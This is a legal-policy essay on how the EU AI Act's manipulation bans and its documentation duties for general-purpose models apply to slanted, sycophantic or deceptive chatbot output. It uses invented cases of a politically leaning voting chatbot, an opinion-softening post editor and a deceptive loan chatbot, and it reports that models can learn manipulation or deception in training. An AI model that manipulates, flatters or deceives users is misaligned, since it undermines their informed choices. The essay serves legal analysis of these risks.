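# The EU AI Act and subtle bias and manipulation in the output of general-purpose AI

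## What the Act regulates, and what is meant by subtle bias and manipulation

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, with the last main stage in August 2028. It binds companies anywhere in the world that offer AI on the EU market. The Act bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive fields such as recruitment or credit scoring. It also places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, postponing several deadlines and extending the list of bans.

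The most familiar general-purpose models are large language models, which learn patterns from large collections of text and generate new text. Chatbots, search engines and writing assistants use these models. People ask them to explain a referendum, summarise the news or tidy up a letter to the editor. The resulting text can favour one side of an argument even if every sentence in it is true and lawful. How far the AI Act covers such text depends on what bias and manipulation mean, and on which part of a product and which company each rule applies to.

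### Communication bias

Adrian Kuenzler, a law scholar at the University of Hong Kong, and Stefan Schmid, a computer scientist at TU Berlin, call this kind of slant "communication bias" in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They define it as the expression, amplification and "systematic favoring of certain social, cultural, or political perspectives" in what language models write, which can affect users' beliefs and, through them, public debate. In their view, EU law addresses it mostly as a by-product of rules with other aims.

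Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise the debate on a wealth tax. The answer gives four arguments in favour, each with a figure, and then one sentence about critics who "worry" about investment. Everything in the answer is accurate, but the user comes away thinking only one side has evidence. In an article that the technology site Stuff republished, Kuenzler wrote that the problem lies in how "ostensibly accurate information is selected, framed and emphasised".

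Communication bias is systematic, meaning that it is a pattern across many answers. A single lopsided answer is weak evidence of it, because a model's wording varies from one attempt to the next. Users are badly placed to notice the pattern because they see only their own conversations, but researchers can find it by comparing many answers. The studies that Kuenzler and Schmid review mostly found liberal leanings and a focus on the United States, though models also took conservative positions on some issues.

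People often use the word "bias" for something else, and four of those other meanings are easy to confuse with this one.

Data bias is skew in the text a model learned from. If most of that text is American, the model may treat the American range of opinion as normal. Kuenzler and Schmid class data bias as one possible cause of communication bias. Balanced training data would not guarantee balanced answers, because slant can also come from a company's deliberate choices or be a side effect of the extra training developers use to stop a model producing toxic content.

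Automation bias is users' tendency to accept what a machine tells them with too little scrutiny. It makes slanted output more effective, but the output is slanted whether or not anyone believes it.

Factual error is the easiest of the four to tell apart, at least in principle. A fact-checker can catch an invented quotation, for example. Communication bias can involve falsehoods but does not require them. Kuenzler and Schmid stress that it can occur in claims that are neither true nor false. Calling one party "pragmatic" and another "controversial" would be an example.

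The AI Act's own meaning of bias is closest to unlawful discrimination. The Digital Omnibus on AI refers to biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Its example is a scoring tool for public permits that excludes certain groups. An investigator can compare how often such a tool refuses permits to different groups, whereas a one-sided summary of a tax debate causes no loss as definite as a refused permit. Discrimination and slant can overlap, for instance when a model describes a minority in demeaning terms, but a system could also treat every group of users identically while giving them all the same slanted account. The phrase "fundamental rights" is broad enough to leave some room for argument about whether it covers political slant.

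### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Communication bias is a property of text, while persuasion and manipulation are ways of influencing a person. Biased text may persuade or manipulate a reader, or do neither if the reader ignores it.

If a user asks whether their town should cut its speed limit to 30 km/h, a chatbot can try to persuade them by arguing for the lower limit with accident figures and reasons that they can check and reject. There is nothing improper in this, and teachers and campaigners do it routinely. Manipulation impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. For example, the chatbot might have learned earlier that a car nearly hit the user's child, and bring up that fright whenever the user raises an objection. Or it might pose as a neutral adviser while following a hidden instruction to promote the lower limit. The AI Act's test for manipulation is narrower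 than this everyday sense because it adds further conditions.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot praises the lower limit to a cyclist and mocks it to a delivery driver. Kuenzler and Schmid raise a similar concern, warning that answers which follow users' preferences at the expense of objective information can create echo chambers and deepen polarisation.

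The wealth-tax summary is harder to classify. The reader can still reason about it, but only from the points the model selected, without knowing what it left out. The summary is mildly manipulative if an informed decision requires a fair picture of the options, but it is one-sided persuasion if manipulation covers only tricks that get around a person's reasoning. Sycophancy poses a different problem, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody favours no perspective overall. An audit that averages over all users could therefore find it balanced even though each user received a slanted answer.

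### One chatbot, two sets of duties

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. OpenAI adds the chat window, user accounts, moderation tools and standing instructions on how to answer.

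A political lean can come from the model or from a product built on it. A lean that comes from the model's training may appear in any product that runs on the model, while other products may not have a lean that comes from one product's standing instructions or filters. Users see only the text, so they cannot tell where the lean came from.

Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule has exceptions in both directions because classification ultimately depends on the range of tasks the model can competently perform.

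The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for example an insurer whose staff draft letters to customers with ChatGPT. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who asks ChatGPT about an election for their own information is not a deployer.

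OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the chatbot, because it developed both. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and offers that system, the model also counts as being on the market, even if the public can reach it only through the chatbot. The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. Accordingly, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models list a chatbot on a web interface as an example of how a model reaches the market. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

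If a travel agency, for example, licenses the model and sells its own trip-planning chatbot, OpenAI remains the provider of the model and the agency becomes the provider of the system. If OpenAI supplies the model outside Europe, the Commission still considers the model to have reached the EU market once the agency offers its chatbot there, and still considers OpenAI the model's provider unless OpenAI has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. In that case, the agency also takes on the provider's duties for the model.

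The agency might also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own data. It would become the provider of the modified model only if this significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a third of the computation used to train the original model, and it concedes that few modifications may currently reach it. A company could change how a model talks about politics with far less computation.

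### The layers of the Act and their dates

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the share of systems that fall into none of the regulated categories at 85%, an estimate made while the Commission was preparing its proposal. The Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capability. All of them carry some duties, and models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, carry more. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities at that level if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A single chatbot can fall under several rows of the table below.

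| Layer | Main content | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Bans on listed practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk systems (Chapter III) | Risk management, data governance, human oversight and other requirements | 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |
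| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking and labelling AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market before August |
| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
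| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates as for all general-purpose models |

Article 113 of the AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with some exceptions. Article 50, which contains the transparency duties, is not one of the exceptions, so those duties began on that day. The amended text in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the same starting date for each set of rules.

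The high-risk rules moved furthest. They would have applied to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that deadline and put them off by sixteen months. The law firm Cooley traced the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready, which left companies with no settled way of showing that they complied. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The Commission's FAQ page still shows older cut-off dates for these existing systems; the Official Journal text prevails.)

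Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their duties under the Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties with fines until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices. Two of them, harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, might relate to slanted text. The others, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, are unrelated to it.

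### Two cases

The following two cases are invented, and each of the Act's layers can be tried on them.

In Case A, a voter in an EU country opens a chatbot three weeks before a national election and asks which party suits them. The chatbot asks a few questions about taxes, housing and migration, then recommends two parties and gives its reasons. It describes the parties' programmes correctly. Across many thousands of such conversations, however, it recommends the same two parties much more often than the voters' answers would justify. The company that offers the chatbot also developed the model. It advertises the product as an assistant for everyday tasks and has never promoted it as a source of voting advice. Nobody at the company decided to favour these parties or wrote an instruction to do so, and the voter has no reason to suspect the bias.

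In Case B, a large social media platform adds an "improve my post" button below the text box. The tool behind it runs on a model that the platform licenses from another company. A user types three angry, misspelt sentences against a plan to build flats beside a park and presses the button. The tool corrects the spelling, but it also changes "I am against this" to "I have some concerns about how this will be done". The user wanted better prose and did not ask for a milder opinion. They skim the new version, find that it reads well and post it under their own name. Other users use the button on their own posts about the plan, and the tool keeps shifting them in the same direction. People reading the discussion see what look like their neighbours' opinions and cannot tell that an AI helped write them.

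## The ban on manipulative and exploitative AI systems (Article 5)

Article 5 contains the AI Act's outright bans, and the first two on its list come closest to what happens in Case A and Case B. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to providers and deployers of AI systems, including general-purpose systems such as chatbots. (The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also uses the term "harmful manipulation", but for a risk that developers of the most capable models must assess.)

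Legislators left the main terms of the ban undefined, although *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) had proposed definitions for several of them, including "deceptive techniques" and "informed decisions", while the Act was still a draft. The main aid to interpretation is therefore the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July as C(2025) 5052. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

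### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, if all of the following are true:

1. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting how a person or group behaves.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
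4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, treats that link as a separate condition. The ban does not apply if any condition is unmet, however objectionable the system. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines.

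### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The Commission's examples include images flashed too briefly to notice and speech hidden under other sounds. *Recital 29*, which accompanies both bans, refers to audio, image and video stimuli that people cannot perceive. A biased answer hardly fits this description, because the user can read every word of it.

One of the Commission's examples, "misdirection", comes closer. It means drawing a person's attention to some content so that they overlook other content. The wealth-tax summary arguably does this with its four well-documented arguments on one side. However, its reader mostly misses information that the summary leaves out, and if omission counted as subliminal, most one-sided writing would too.

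The Commission considers techniques purposefully manipulative if they are designed to, or "objectively aim" to, influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, for example through messages tailored to someone's personal data. Under Recital 29, a technique can count as manipulative even if people know about it, provided they cannot resist it, so telling users that they are talking to an AI is not a complete defence.

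The ban can apply even if nobody at the company chose the manipulative technique. The Commission explains that a system may learn to manipulate from training data that contain many examples of manipulation, or from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that rate well. If flattery or pressure earns good ratings, the model will tend to flatter or pressure its users. The Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour from the ban, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. It gives no test for telling a learned technique from an incidental one.

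Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. A system may also learn to deceive without anyone intending it, because deception improved its performance in training.

Whether the ban covers accurate but slanted text depends largely on the word "misleading". The Commission draws on EU consumer law for guidance on distorted behaviour, and notes that under the Court of Justice's case law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. If courts applied the same idea to chatbots, a summary could be deceptive even if every sentence in it were true. This is probably the best argument for applying the ban to communication bias, but a court would find it far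 harder to establish what a fair summary of a tax debate would contain than what a shopper needed to know about a laptop's price.

Chatbots also produce falsehoods by accident, which developers call hallucinations. The Commission accepts that these may not amount to a deceptive technique, in particular if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. It adds the condition that the system must not be intended for, or deployed in, sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, and it names elections as one of them. A company whose general-purpose chatbot answers voters' questions therefore cannot be sure that this allowance protects it.

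### Distorted behaviour and informed decisions

The second element is met if the system has the objective of distorting behaviour or the technique has that effect. The Commission accepts that the objective can be the provider's, the deployer's or one implicit in how the system works. The effect need not have occurred yet if there is sufficient evidence, from research or real-life use of the system, that it is likely.

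The Commission illustrates this with a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. The ban applies, even though the provider did not intend any harm, if the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and steers them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and one of them could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result.

The Commission interprets "appreciably impairing" as substantially reducing someone's ability to decide for themselves, including their ability to form opinions and beliefs. An informed decision, in its view, requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Someone who does not know that a chatbot leans towards two parties lacks this last kind of knowledge. But most users know little about how chatbots influence them, so this gap alone can hardly be enough for the ban to apply,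 and the technique has to cause the impairment.

Authorities usually judge a system by its effect on the average person in the group it affects. Under consumer law, that person is presumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. If a system tailors its messages so closely to each user that an average is not informative, the Commission allows authorities to examine its effect on particular individuals instead. This could matter for a sycophantic chatbot, which slants its answers differently for each user.

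The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open influence that gives people relevant and accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Appeals to emotion are allowed. Consent can also make a difference. For example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if learners know about them and freely agree. Under Recital 29, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. The Commission expects a similar result for targeted political advertising that follows the EU's rules on consent and disclosure.

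Slanted answers only partly fit the Commission's description of persuasion. Their content may be accurate, but persuasion also involves explaining the system's objectives and how it works, and a company cannot explain a slant it has not noticed. That does not make the answers manipulative in law, since an authority would still have to prove each of the five elements.

### Significant harm

Most everyday manipulation falls outside the ban because it does too little harm. The Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. A chatbot that encourages self-harm easily meets the threshold for harm, as does one that causes serious financial losses by offering fraudulent products. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking does not meet it, even though quitting causes some stress and discomfort.

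To decide whether harm is significant, authorities are to consider:

- how severe it is, and whether several kinds of harm occur together;
- the context, including the cumulative effect of repeated actions;
- how intense it is and how many people it affects;
- how vulnerable those people are;
- how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

Recital 29 expressly includes harms that accumulate over time, which matters for chatbots because people may talk to them every day for months. It also mentions harm to groups. The Commission wants authorities to consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as immediate ones, but says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Read strictly, that would exclude a tiny effect on each of ten million people, even if the total harm were large.

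The harm must also be reasonably likely. The Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen it and took suitable measures to prevent it. Harm caused by outside factors that they could neither foresee nor control does not count. For example, a provider may be unable to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in their private life.

### Exploiting vulnerable people: Article 5(1)(b)

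The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the system uses. As in point (a), the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban does not separately require that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that their vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

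Age covers children and older people. Recital 29 gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of social or economic situations. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count. Loneliness and personal grievances do not count, because anyone can experience them, but a system that exploits them might fall under point (a).

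Political inexperience and indecision are not on the list either. A chatbot that gives every voter the same slanted advice does not exploit a protected vulnerability, even if some of those voters are old or poor. Similarly, the Commission says that systems that unintentionally disadvantage poorer people because of biased training data do not automatically fall under the ban. The ban can apply, however, if the provider knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such people and is likely to cause them significant harm, yet fails to correct it.

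Point (b) can apply to political content when a system targets particular people. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot detects discontent among migrant users and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence. In another, a chatbot directs misinformation or hate speech at vulnerable groups, which may lead to polarisation, radicalisation and possibly injuries and deaths. These examples are much more extreme than a mildly one-sided summary, but they show that the Commission considers some political influence to fall under Article 5.

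### Does the ban require intent?

The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent to manipulate, but "or the effect" suggests that it doesn't. This tension comes from the drafting history. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort behaviour and that caused physical or psychological harm. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) interprets "in order to" as a requirement of intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and distortion that is merely an effect of the system. The word "purposefully" was added with the wider list of techniques.

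It is fairly clear that the ban does not require a provider to intend to harm people or distort their behaviour. Recital 29 states that neither a provider nor a deployer need intend significant harm, and the words "or the effect" in Article 5 mean that distortion need not be intended either. There is dispute about whether the provider must intend to use a manipulative technique.

The Commission reads "purposefully" as describing the technique rather than anyone's state of mind. A technique qualifies if it objectively aims to undermine free choice, even if an AI system learned it in training. In the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", the adverb could apply to both adjectives or only to "manipulative". The Commission lists deceptive techniques separately, so in its reading "purposefully" does not apply to deception.

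The legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, hold the opposite view. They read "purposefully" as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose, which leaves fluent, slanted text outside the ban if it contains nothing false. They treat this as a gap in the law, because a language model "need not 'intend' to manipulate" and manipulation can emerge from design choices and training.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) takes a position between these two. Krook argues that under the Act, the law can treat a provider as having intended the harm from its system's manipulation if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. Krook relies on a recital from the European Parliament's 2023 draft, but the final Recital 29 keeps its main point that intent to harm is unnecessary. Even so, Krook considers "purposefully" an exceptionally high bar.

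Krook applies this to the case of a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot. Krook argues that providers can now foresee this kind of harm because the case is public. Yet the man was already in despair, so it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused his death. The company had also wanted to keep users engaged, which a user's death does not serve. It would be even harder to prove that a chatbot changed someone's vote, since these doubts arise even when there is a death and weeks of recorded conversations.

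The word "effect" has a use even on the strict reading, so it does not settle the dispute. Suppose a developer who only wants to increase usage makes a companion chatbot plead with users who try to log off, and some of them stop sleeping properly. The damage to their health is an unintended effect of a purposeful technique. A better argument for the Commission is that Article 5 refers to a system that "deploys" techniques, and developers of language models do not choose most of what their models learn. If the law required a human purpose, the ban would miss much of the manipulation that is particular to AI. The best argument on the other side is that "purposefully" must exclude something, and that a provision with such high fines should give companies clear warning. The Commission's exclusion of incidental manipulation partly answers this, but the test mentioned above is still missing.

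The two readings mostly lead to the same result for an accidental political lean. Li, Yi and Chen would find no purpose behind it, and the Commission could treat it as incidental. The readings differ more over sycophancy. If training has taught a chatbot to flatter people into agreement, it has learned something resembling a manipulative technique, even though its developers may have been trying to prevent it.

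### Is a distorted vote significant harm?

Even if an authority could prove that a chatbot used a deceptive technique and changed how people voted, it would still have to show significant harm, the requirement on which the text gives the least guidance.

Several points count against including votes. Recital 29 mentions effects on physical and psychological health and on financial interests, and the Commission's list of the main harms follows it closely. A voter who picks a party that suits them less well suffers no obvious harm of these kinds. Similarly, the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that profiling people for political targeting could have a "significant effect" on them under EU data protection law without causing "significant harm" under the AI Act.

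On the other hand, the recital introduces its list with "in particular", so the list is not complete. Article 5 does not limit the kind of harm and expressly includes harm to groups. Some of the Commission's criteria also fit elections well, since an election result affects everyone in a country and usually stands for years. The Commission recognises that manipulation can cause broader societal harm, points out that the Act is meant to protect democracy, and counts elections among the contexts where serious consequences are likely.

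The narrower view is more convincing for now. The Commission mostly treats societal harm as an addition to individual harm, and its example of polarisation ends in violence. Together with the requirement of material effects on individuals and the call for narrow interpretation, this leaves little room for a harm that consists only of a distorted vote. A court could still decide differently, most plausibly if someone had secretly manipulated many voters in a close election.

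A narrowed range of views is even harder to bring under the ban. Li and colleagues describe how a model can create the impression of a consensus by presenting only a limited perspective, and they warn that frequent use could make people's beliefs converge and push minority views aside. This may damage public debate, but Article 5(1)(a) requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and a slow convergence of opinion may involve no particular decision. The harm also falls more on society than on any identifiable person.

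Consumer law does not fill this gap. As the Commission notes, it does not require significant harm, but it protects consumers in their dealings with businesses. Its test concerns decisions such as whether to buy something and does not cover voting.

### Three cases compared

The ban clearly covers a third invented case, Case C. A lender offers a free money-advice chatbot and secretly instructs it to look for users who are behind on their bills. The chatbot falsely tells them that their bank will freeze their account within hours, then presents the lender's loan, at a ruinous interest rate, as the only way out. Thousands of people take the loan, and many lose their savings.

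| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Case A: voting advice | Case B: "improve my post" | Case C: loan chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes, deceptive |
| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Possible effect | Possible effect | Yes, objective |
| Ability to make an informed decision appreciably impaired | Possible | Doubtful | Yes |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Likely for some voters | Likely for many users | Yes |
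| Significant harm | Probably not | Almost certainly not | Yes, financial |

Case C could also fall under point (b), because the chatbot singles out people in financial difficulty. The Commission suggests applying point (b) when a system targets a protected group in this way.

In Case A, the ban could apply even though the company never promoted the chatbot for voting advice, because the ban covers systems whatever their intended purpose. But the chatbot may not use a manipulative technique, since nobody chose to make it favour two parties, and that tendency does not obviously exploit voters' psychology. An authority would have a better argument that the chatbot is deceptive, because it presents its recommendations as the result of the voter's own answers, which is misleading for some voters. The authority could also argue that those voters were unable to make an informed decision, especially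 if they consulted nothing else. Even so, the case would probably fail for lack of significant harm.

Small changes to the facts would strengthen the case for applying the ban. If outside researchers had published evidence of the lean and the company had ignored it, the company would find it harder to call the lean incidental. If an executive had secretly ordered that the chatbot favour the two parties, there would be both a deceptive technique and an objective of distorting votes. The dispute over harm would remain in both cases, so the ban might not cover even deliberate, hidden electoral manipulation by a chatbot.

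In Case B, the user's decision is easier to identify. They publish a milder opinion than the one they wrote, and would probably not have done so without the tool. A button labelled "improve my post" arguably misleads people if it also changes what they say. The platform could reply that the user saw the new version before posting it, and that a reasonably observant person would have noticed the change. This argument makes a substantial impairment doubtful, but it is weaker for longer texts, where a small shift is easy to miss.

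The people who read the discussion never see the original posts, so they cannot make the same check. They may misjudge what their neighbours think and decide, for example, not to attend a meeting about the flats. Neither they nor the users who posted suffer anything close to the harms the Commission describes, so Case B does not meet the last element even if it meets all the others.

### Safeguards, fines and enforcement

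The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems not to market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. For a chatbot, these may include safe design, technical filters, restrictions on use and user controls. Providers should also forbid prohibited uses in their terms and give deployers suitable instructions. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards.

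Providers must take feasible and proportionate measures to prevent the significant harm that the ban covers. A company that tests whether its chatbot encourages self-harm is therefore doing what the Commission asks, but the guidelines do not clearly require it to test whether the chatbot favours a political party.

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus on AI added two other bans, which apply from 2 December 2026 and cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

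National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. In February 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. Regulators might begin with the kinds of systems they use as examples. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, on its page *Prohibited practices*, illustrates the manipulation ban with chatbots that promote self-harm or encourage violence, and with systems that impersonate people.

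## Duties on general-purpose models: documentation and systemic risk (Articles 53 and 55)

The bans in Article 5 depend on what an AI system does to people. Articles 53 and 55 apply earlier, requiring companies that develop general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to look for large-scale risks before release. A political lean too mild to count as prohibited manipulation could still matter under these articles if either one requires a company to look for it.

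### What every provider must document

Four duties apply to all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
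- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

None of these duties mentions bias. Two annexes specify the minimum content of the documentation, and only *Annex XI*, which covers the documentation for authorities, mentions bias. It requires a provider to describe its training, testing and validation data, including where the data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned them, and "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable".

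This duty requires a provider to describe any methods it uses. It does not require the provider to use any, report the results or correct anything. The phrase also appears in an item about data, so it most naturally refers to biases in the data. A bias that arises later, for instance when developers train the model on human feedback, could fall outside the duty entirely.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies the same reading of the phrase. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the Act. The Code's Transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* that providers can fill in. One field is for the methods, "if any", that the provider used while acquiring or processing data to address identifiable biases in the training data. The recommended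 length is 200 words, compared with 400 for the field above it, on illegal content and other unsuitable data. A company that did nothing about bias could complete the field with one sentence saying so.

Other parts of the form may be more revealing, although the word doesn't appear in them. A provider must describe what it designed the model to optimise for, and how and why it made its main design choices in training. If a company had deliberately trained its model to sound moderate on political questions, that choice ought to appear here.

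Article 53 requires providers to document the model's evaluation, and for models with systemic risk, Annex XI adds the evaluation criteria, the metrics and any measures to align or fine-tune the model. A provider that had tested its model for political slant would therefore struggle to justify omitting the results. But this transparency rule also gives providers a reason not to test, because they would then have no results to report.

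### Who sees the documentation

The AI Office and national authorities can see the bias field only if the AI Office requests it. Under the form's terms, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the authorities' tasks. Confidentiality rules apply to whatever the provider hands over.

Annex XII lists the minimum information that providers must give to companies that build products on the model, and it does not mention bias. It covers the type and origin of the training data, how the provider curated them, and technical matters such as the model's size and the formats it accepts.

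*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, requires signatories to answer requests for further information that a company needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The platform in Case B could ask its supplier whether the model changes the opinions people express when it corrects their prose, though the supplier may not know. If the model cannot correct prose without changing opinions, that is surely a limitation in the ordinary sense, but it is less certain that it is one in the legal sense.

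*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found that language models shifted the opinions in posts they had been told only to improve. The computer scientist Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, consider it unclear whether Article 53 requires providers to test for such shifts, prevent them or disclose them.

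The public sees only the summary of training content. According to the European Commission, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. It might also help a researcher studying bias, for example by showing that the news sites in the data were mostly American. But skewed data are only one cause of slanted answers, and the summary does not cover the others. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation but does not require it.

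| Document | What it contains about bias | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| The Code's documentation form | Methods for addressing biases in training data, if any | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Nothing specific | Those companies |
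| Public summary of training content | Nothing specific, though readers may notice skewed sources | Everyone |

Providers need not prepare documentation for authorities or other companies for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about its architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

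The Digital Omnibus on AI left these duties unchanged but made some testing easier. The new Article 4a allows providers of general-purpose models to exceptionally use sensitive personal data, including political opinions, to detect and correct certain biases. A company could need such data to check whether its chatbot gives conservative and left-wing users different answers to the same question. The permission covers only bias in the Act's own sense, which is close to unlawful discrimination, and applies only if other data would not suffice. The article also "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

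Article 53 does not require a provider to test its model's answers for political slant or to correct any slant it finds. Any such duty has to come from the rules on systemic risk.

### Which models have systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model through the products built on it to their users.

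The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover a slanted chatbot's possible effects on an election, but the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is much harder to satisfy.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

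The threshold matters for tools like the one in Case B, because correcting a post does not take a leading model. One of the models in which Tsirtsis and colleagues found a slant was Google's Gemma 3 12B. It has about 12 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the two numbers together and then by six:

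6 × (12 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations

That is less than a tenth of the threshold, although the computation used for any larger model that helped to train it might also count. On this estimate, Article 55 would apply only if the Commission designated the model, however strongly the model slanted people's posts.

### Recital 110 and the four duties

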